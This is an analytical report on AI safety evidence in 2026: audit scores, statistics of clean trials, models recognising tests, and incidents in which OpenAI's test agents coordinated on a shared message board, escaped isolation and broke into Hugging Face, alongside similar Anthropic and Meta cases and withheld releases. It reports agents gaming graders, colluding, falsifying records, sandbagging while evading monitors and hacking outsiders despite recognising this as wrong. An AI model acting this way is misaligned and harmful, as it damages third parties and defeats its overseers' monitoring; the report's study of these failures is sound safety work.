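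The grades are expert opinions, so the second decimal place may not be meaningful. Each reviewer chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, and one domain covers "existential safety", where no company got better than a D+. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably give that domain much less weight. Changing the weights would not much improve the lowest overall grades, however, because Mistral got an F in five of the six domains and a D- in the other.

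The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses narrower questions, which leave less room for subjective judgment. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers publicly disclose about their data, models and use. Kapoor is a co-author, so one side of the debate over the normal-technology thesis helped collect this evidence. The team scored 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

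Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports an average transparency score of 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls the drop significant. Some of it must come from the method, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies that disclose very little. But they also found that companies were disclosing less about training data, computing power and what happens after release. IBM could score 95 by disclosing nearly everything the researchers asked about, whether or not its models are safe.

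The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allow a more direct check, because the companies wrote down what they would do. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to set thresholds in them for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

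In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recorded that Z.ai, one of the original signatories, had still not published a framework, and advised Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Commitments to pause have fared worse. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs. Some made them depend on what competitors do, although the commitments should have prevented that kind of race.

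All of these audits grade paperwork, but a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 tests the models themselves on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate at which models cheated to get a good score ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was given succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against one Google model and 94.3% of the time against an open Nvidia model. Gray Swan says it pays for this work itself and controls the findings, although it also tests models with OpenAI and built some of its benchmarks with Nvidia.

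### The numbers that aviation and nuclear power aim for

Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies almost never state how much risk they would accept as a number. Aviation has done so for decades. American regulators want any single failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. The number came from a rough calculation. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, about a tenth of them because a system failed, and engineers assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways of failing catastrophically. Each was therefore allowed

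10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Engineers confirm this by measuring how often parts fail and combining the results, rather than by flying a prototype for billions of hours. If either of two independent systems can keep an aircraft flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't hold when the failures are not independent or when there is no second system, as with MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time.

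Software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, so aviation regulators ask for written requirements, reviews, and tests that exercise every part of the code, rather than a failure probability for it. This approach is less reassuring for AI than the one-in-a-billion figure suggests, because a frontier model has no complete list of requirements and nobody can read its billions of parameters line by line.

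The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one serious core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, and the cores of at least five large ones have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 years of operation. This does not prove that the engineers' calculations were wrong, because most of the world's reactors never had to meet the American goal and many are old designs. But a stated number is useful because people can compare it with what happened.

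### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

The 3/*n* rule for clean trials has a short derivation. Suppose a chatbot fails seriously in a fraction *p* of conversations, and that one conversation tells you nothing about the next. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* conversations is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would manage it only 5% of the time:

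(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3. Hence

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

To support a claim of less than one failure in a million conversations, testers need about 3 million conversations without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million in total.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation in California, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death, which matches the paper's well-known figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's safety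 comparisons therefore rely largely on injuries and other crashes, which happen often enough to compare.

System cards contain much smaller numbers. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks with Astra. Some went wrong, though Astra received only about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If all had gone well, the test would have supported a claim of less than one failure in 18,000. Human testers can prove far less. Ten people who each hold two half-hour conversations an hour for three eight-hour days would produce about 480 conversations, ignoring breaks. With no failures, they could claim a failure rate below one in 160.

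Computers can easily hold 3 million test conversations, but someone has to recognise the failures. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, people will have 3,000 false alarms to read. If it misses the kind of failure that matters, the test will seem to show that no such failures occurred. The test conversations must also resemble the ones users will have later.

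Developers could run fewer trials by testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the failure rates, as is done in aviation. If a model gives dangerous help in one case in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one in 1,000 of those, the combination fails once in a million, and 3,000 clean trials of each part would support the claim. Developers do add such filters, but the multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently, and a clever attacker looks for one request that gets past both.

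### When release is the better test

If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users who each have one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,200 failures every week. Its users have 3 million conversations, the number that testers needed, in about 25 minutes. No laboratory can match that volume, and users bring real problems, while testers have to invent them.

For small harms, this is a good argument for releasing a product and fixing what goes wrong, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If the failure is a rude answer or a wrong recipe, 1,200 a week is tolerable, and many of the people affected will complain. Starting with 1% of users is better still. The developer would collect 3 million conversations in about 42 hours, and at a rate of one in a million these would contain about three failures, the same number as at full scale. During a week of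 investigation, about 12 more failures would occur, compared with 1,200 if everyone had the product.

Users have to be able to see the failure, though, and the 25 minutes don't help if the result takes years to appear.

The argument fails for rare disasters. If one conversation in 100 billion helped somebody cause a catastrophe, 3 million clean conversations would not reveal the risk. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, the first such case would take about a year and a half to appear on average, and learning from it would probably come too late to prevent the harm. The same is true of irreversible harms at any frequency, such as the theft of a password.

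The formula assumes that *p* is a fixed property of the system, like the chance of rolling a six, but attackers break this assumption. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it again and tell others, so the failure rate can rise from one in a million to nearly 100% within a day for anyone who knows the trick. Testing by people who look for weaknesses is therefore more useful here than any number of ordinary conversations. Even then, a failed search shows only that these people found nothing in the time they had.

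### Models that recognise tests

The discussion so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. They also noted that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

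At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour on a test of whether an AI agent respects the warnings it meets during a long task with their behaviour in comparable situations from anonymised records of real programming work. Contrary to what one might expect, all six did worse when they suspected a test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

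The likely reason is that the models guessed the purpose of the test and often guessed wrong. Their written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, the rate fell to 22.8%, presumably because it mistook the warning for an attack. In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

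This is better evidence than a simple correlation, though the real tasks only roughly matched the tests and all the models came from one company. An outside researcher, peralice (2026), reported a more worrying result for an Anthropic model in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In a task that offered an easy way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when a line in the instructions said that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice has since toned down the title.

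A test can make a model look either worse or better than it is, so developers can't correct the results by a fixed amount. Running a longer test doesn't help either, because even three million trials without a failure show only how the model behaves in similar trials.

AI models are increasingly recognising when they are being tested, and the problem is not confined to American companies. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 model showed more signs of recognising tests than its September one. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the research lab Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly American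 levels within months.

Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. But when OpenAI told Astra to sandbag without getting caught, the model succeeded and left less evidence of sandbagging in its reasoning than its predecessor did. OpenAI notes that it asked for this behaviour and did not see it unprompted. Monitoring that misses sandbagging on request would probably also miss it when unprompted, so finding no signs of it is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

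OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation of models in use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that what these agents find depends on the access and resources they get, and doesn't show how often a problem occurs in practice. Estimates of the same kind of behaviour can also differ widely. Gray Swan's tracker puts the cheating rate of Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, while peralice gives about 30% on another benchmark. Both figures may be correct for their own tasks, but neither is a general rate for the model.

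### Tests that have become too easy

METR measures how long a task an AI model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of the model's success against the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. It could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

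The suite has too few hard tasks to show where the strongest models start to fail. It can still establish a minimum for what a model can do, but somebody deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs an upper limit. Writing longer tasks is slow because METR has to pay experts to spend days or weeks on each one, and models may improve before it has finished.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem with Astra. It dropped two older tests of hidden instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores, and it now relies on harder conversations instead of its older standard safety tests. It is right to replace tests that have become too easy, but scores on the old and new tests are not comparable, which makes it harder to tell whether models are getting safer over the years.

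### The reply that safety depends on use

Some critics think that better model tests would not address how harm arises. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that harm comes from how a model interacts with people, other machines and its surroundings, so reliable software can still be dangerous in the wrong place. He called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron and expected licences for models to help companies more than the public. He recommended system safety methods, which were developed for software in nuclear plants and aircraft and start from a particular use and the ways it can go wrong.

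Narayanan and Kapoor had expressed a similar view in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), using phishing emails as an example. A message asking somebody to open a document may be ordinary, and only the sender and the attachment make it an attack. The model that writes the message has access to neither. On this view, no number of trials on the model alone could show that it won't help with phishing.

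Dobbe compares AI developers to the Peanut Corporation of America, which retested contaminated peanuts until it got a clean result. He offers no evidence that any developer has done this, but the comparison is a useful warning to anyone who lets a company choose which results to report. If a test wrongly clears a bad batch 20% of the time, five independent tests have about a 67% chance of clearing it at least once.

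He is right that no model test can certify a chatbot for a hospital, as the Oxford trial of medical advice suggests. But he goes too far in claiming that testing models does nothing for real safety. A model keeps its ability to find and exploit software flaws wherever it is deployed. A test can prove that a model has this ability with one working exploit, though it can't rule the ability out even after millions of failures. A test that finds such an ability provides the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

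Dobbe's own method needs somebody who knows what the system will be used for, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know this. OpenAI partly addresses the problem by building tests from difficult conversations that users have had, but these tests reflect only past uses. On 29 September, 26 days after it released Astra, OpenAI had to add an appendix to the model's system card because it had used the model to build "dots", agents that stay on all the time.

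## Incidents during testing and internal use

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at another company. Nobody had released or adopted a product for this purpose, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage. The incident appears to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks are realised when people deploy it, not when a company develops it.

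### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, though it could not yet tell which model was behind the attack, as Willison notes. Ingram's *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* quotes the company as saying that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it told the public a day later.

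The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It relied instead on a closed environment that should have kept the agents off the internet. The report also describes two months of trouble before the break-in:

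| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages during training runs; some reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this, but it continued |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the same service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and paused some tests |
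| 7–8 July | Found new ways to exchange messages and get online after the tests resumed | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the test and connected the two cases |

OpenAI's early-July fix lasted about a day. The company admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in its monitoring and governance. One team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand what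 such messages meant. Complaints from Microsoft's trial of Sydney in India had been lost in much the same way.

In under 13 hours, the attacking agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including those that had coordinated the attack, and outside investigators could not find out why. The attack was therefore already losing strength when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

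### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems. Cotra had questioned Narayanan about internal use the year before. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that tens of thousands of agents had taken the test, each supposedly in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had set up, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a version with more safeguards.

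The trouble began with a fault in the test. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI checked its own records and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved.

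Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to pass without doing them. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they had read the research paper about the test and inferred that a grader would check their methods. They went to Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this grader. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had, without attacking anyone.

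Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined it anyway, because the research on cheating seemed useful and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Accounts from late July, a few days before Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning, had made the agents sound more innocent. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI had not known it was hacking, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

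The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent. Here one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did within hours, so the 700 attackers count as one event, not 700. A developer could run thousands of trials on single agents without an incident and learn little about how agents behave once they find each other.

OpenAI's report traces the behaviour to training, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks and had sometimes been rewarded for cheating. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, found the original, copied it and scored well. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, as did probing the surrounding computers for weaknesses. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop. Its report calls the incident an outlier that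 needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. That description fits the damage to Hugging Face better than the behaviour, which appears in OpenAI's timeline in May, June and July.

OpenAI also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems under the instructions and software that surround its products. The company ran these experiments itself, after the event, and calls them preliminary. If the figure holds, the released product was much safer than the same kind of model under test. That is reassuring for customers, but less so for everyone else, because tests of maximum ability deliberately remove the safeguards. A hundredfold reduction would also still leave seven attackers out of 700, and it took only one agent to find the login details that let the others in.

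### How far to trust the reports

The victim, the company responsible and a team of invited outsiders each wrote an account of the break-in. The outsiders spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed the seven questions with them, set the dates and could remove confidential material from the text. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals. But the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only evidence for its explanation of the cause in training.

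The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, because most were extremely long. They caught it making mistakes and describing malicious acts too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, in small and obvious trials. These problems don't cast much doubt on the main events, which also appear in Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records, but they weaken the more detailed claims about motive, because the team could not run the research model again to test them.

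Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their wording. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and thought the law should require this after a serious incident if companies would not offer it. METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It accepts that this could take months.

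### Other companies, other tests

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its own hacking system had got into the real systems of three organisations without permission, according to Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* Its agents were also being evaluated, but they got in for a different reason. They were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which a hacker has to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions wrongly said that there was no internet access and set no limits on what Claude could touch, so Claude treated the real systems as part of the game, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The institute still sees the same tendency as in OpenAI's case, because the model carried on after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. A human contractor with the same instructions might well have mistaken the real systems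 for part of the game, but would, one hopes, have stopped after noticing a problem.

Meta then announced, as Newport also recounts, that one of its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The incident counts against the claim about deployment only if the agent was being trained or tested, because an agent doing ordinary work for its owner is deployed by any definition. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute published its own report on unsanctioned behaviour by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in cyber tests.

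| Case | Stage | Who wrote the account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchanging messages and getting online, May | Training | OpenAI; an outside researcher later added to it |
| Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Hugging Face; OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
| Three organisations, disclosed in July | Evaluation | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Anthropic agents in cyber tests, reported in August | Evaluation | AISI |

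The outside researcher in the first row is Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a 27-year-old in Bielefeld, Germany. In September he found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. OpenAI had disclosed part of this, but researchers who saw his evidence thought the activity went further than that and looked like an attempt to map the network. They found no sign that the attempt had succeeded. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, adds that outsiders have since linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them.

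All of these reports show that agents can harm outsiders before release, and the longer ones explain how, but they do not show how often it happens. Nobody has published the number of test and training runs across the industry, and the number of known incidents is a minimum, because companies can report only what they notice and outsiders keep finding more. The reports also come mostly from hacking tests, where developers remove safeguards and check closely afterwards. OpenAI's May cases are important because they began with a spreadsheet exercise and a missing file about proteins rather than a hacking test.

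### Development or deployment?

If deployment means release to customers, the cases refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks are realised only on deployment. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and was harmed by a model that was not on sale. The claim holds if deployment includes internal deployment, because a model stored on a disk harms nobody, and these agents were acting on real computers that turned out to have a route to the internet.

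The sentence holds under the wider definition, but the conclusion Narayanan and Kapoor draw from it becomes weaker. They expected a long causal chain to give many people a chance to step in, but in July the chain was very short. No customer had to decide whether to trust the model, and no regulator had to approve its use. Only OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and in June the staff on call had advised that this was unnecessary.

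There is a good case for treating the affair as bad engineering. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out in WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's talk of an AI civilisation and a conspiracy because she thinks it distracts from OpenAI's human failures. Most of OpenAI's own remedies are familiar to security engineers, such as giving each program as little access as possible, separating the networks, and never relying on a single barrier. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", though they make attackers far more capable.

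Cools also said that the AI had followed its instructions, but the later investigation contradicts him. Each agent's instructions were to use one particular flaw, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that limit. Misconfiguration was largely the problem at Anthropic, but it was only part of the problem at OpenAI, whose agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Nobody could have removed those flaws by working through a checklist.

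In September 2025, ten months before the attack, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI, one of the richest developers in the world, then failed to do it for two months. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had hardly tried, since stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the attack and required no scientific breakthrough. But then their argument also depends on companies using the good controls that exist, and a company has less reason to use them when another company bears much of the loss.

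The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, expressed the ordinary reading in the title of *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The term "normal accident", which is less reassuring than it sounds, comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He argued in 1984 that serious accidents are inevitable in some complicated systems with tightly connected parts, however careful the operators are. He wanted society to abandon a few such technologies altogether, including nuclear power.

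Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University did see something new, telling WVPE that he had never seen a language model act with so much autonomy in a hacking operation. Kokotajlo saw less novelty. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that AI systems had already cheated, ignored instructions and hacked things when asked to, and that this incident combined these behaviors in one real event. The interview took place in late July, before the two long reports, and its account of agents looking for an answer key is now out of date. His main worry doesn't depend on that detail. He thinks the agents were pursuing a good score on a short test, but that future agents will pursue goals that take months, such as profits or victory in a war, and that their failures will be on the scale of those goals.

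Kokotajlo's interviewer asked why companies couldn't just keep fixing such problems as they appeared, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Kokotajlo answered that a clever enough system might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for that fear, because the agents described their cheating openly in their reasoning and mostly tried to fool an automatic grader, not people. The attack was also noisy, and the victim caught it. Cotra, speaking only for herself in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

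Hugging Face's response is the best evidence here for resilience. It noticed the intruders, shut them out and told the public, all before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face used Chinese models because it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's to defend itself. The American government had made the companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restricting powerful models could hurt defenders, as it did here.

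### Licensing the experiment

Some fields are regulated before there is a product. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in her building, and became the last person known to have died of it. No rule about sales could have protected her, because nobody was selling anything.

In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it may hold any of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins. The FBI checks the people who will have access, inspectors visit, and the laboratory must report any loss or release. Some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate permission. Medicine and aviation have milder rules. Since 1963, a company has had to send the FDA its plans before trying a new drug on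 people. The lack of such a rule had let thalidomide reach American patients as samples. A prototype aircraft needs a special certificate, and its pilots normally have to test it over open water or thinly populated land.

A licence does not guarantee containment. In 2015 the US Army discovered that one of its laboratories in Utah had for years been sending live anthrax to other laboratories because its staff believed they had killed the bacteria. OpenAI made the same kind of mistake when it believed its agents were isolated, and an inspector might have believed it too. The duty to report would probably have done more good, because if OpenAI had had to tell a regulator that agents had seized administrator control of an internal service in June, someone outside the company would have had a reason to ask hard questions before the tests resumed on 7 July.

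The pathogen rules would be hard to copy for AI because a laboratory usually knows that it holds anthrax, whereas a developer runs these tests partly to find out how dangerous its model is. If only the tests needed a licence, a company could escape the burden by testing less, which would leave everyone worse off. A licence for hacking tests would also not have covered the May incidents, which happened in ordinary training. It would make more sense to license the facility, as the pathogen rules do, and to require the strongest containment whenever a developer switches off the safeguards of a model that is already good at hacking. *Certified Safe* goes further by calling for approval before training.

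Narayanan and Kapoor object to licences partly because licences burden companies that did not cause the harm. That objection is reasonable when a criminal misuses a company's model, but it is much weaker here because OpenAI built the agents, gave them the task, switched off their safeguards and ran them on its own computers.

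## Withheld releases and new laws

In December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required a licence for such tests. By then, though, AI companies had withheld or withdrawn several models, and lawmakers had passed rules that mostly require developers to describe their own precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to respond in roughly this way as AI enters consequential uses. Asking who could have forced each decision helps in judging the response, because a company can reverse a choice it made voluntarily.

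### What the companies held back

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Who could have compelled it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | April | No clear authority | The public got Fable 5 on 9 June |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | The US Commerce Department, which did | Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | 26 June | The Commerce Department, probably by the same means | Public release on 9 July |
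| OpenAI pauses part of its training | August | No clear authority | The largest run went ahead from 28 August |
| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training | August | No clear authority | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions | September | The European Commission, within the EU | OpenAI planned to widen access in stages |
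| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September | No clear authority | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | The European Commission, within the EU | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company limiting a release without being pressured to. Anthropic offered it only to selected government and technology partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure could find and fix flaws in their software. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, customers worldwide waited two months for Fable 5, a version with more guardrails. Exclusive access is good publicity, but Anthropic still gave up two months of wider sales because of what its strongest model could do.

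OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to call voluntary, although OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that it began with a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of the 20 or so companies. Unnamed sources cited by Tom's Hardware said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had phoned Sam Altman and warned him not to release the model to the public without approval. Altman had good reason to take such a warning seriously, because Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market two weeks earlier. He told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran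 further tests, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration then approved the public release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after the limited release began.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under its own policy. It rated the model at its Critical level, gave the full hacking functions to a small group of testers, and made the general-release version refuse advanced hacking requests. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The case closely resembles the example in "AI as Normal Technology" of a robot that steals the paperclips it was sent to fetch and is returned to the workshop the same day. The shelved release is the best evidence in this dispute that a developer will hold back a finished model because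 of how it behaved in a test. No American law required OpenAI to show anyone that it had corrected the fault before it offered a successor.

OpenAI paused training twice. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. It lasted two weeks and covered training to prepare the latest models for release, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The second pause followed a new escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

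During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI says that it fixed the flaws they had exploited before it resumed training. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the review described a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

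Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Given that length, the training pause is presumably over.

These pauses were real but short. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months, and the geneticists of 1974 stopped some experiments for about seven months. OpenAI decided when its pauses began, what they covered and when the repairs were good enough. A company may make these decisions well, and the search for escape routes seems to have been serious. But an 11-day pause cannot show what OpenAI would do if a repair took a year and a competitor kept training.

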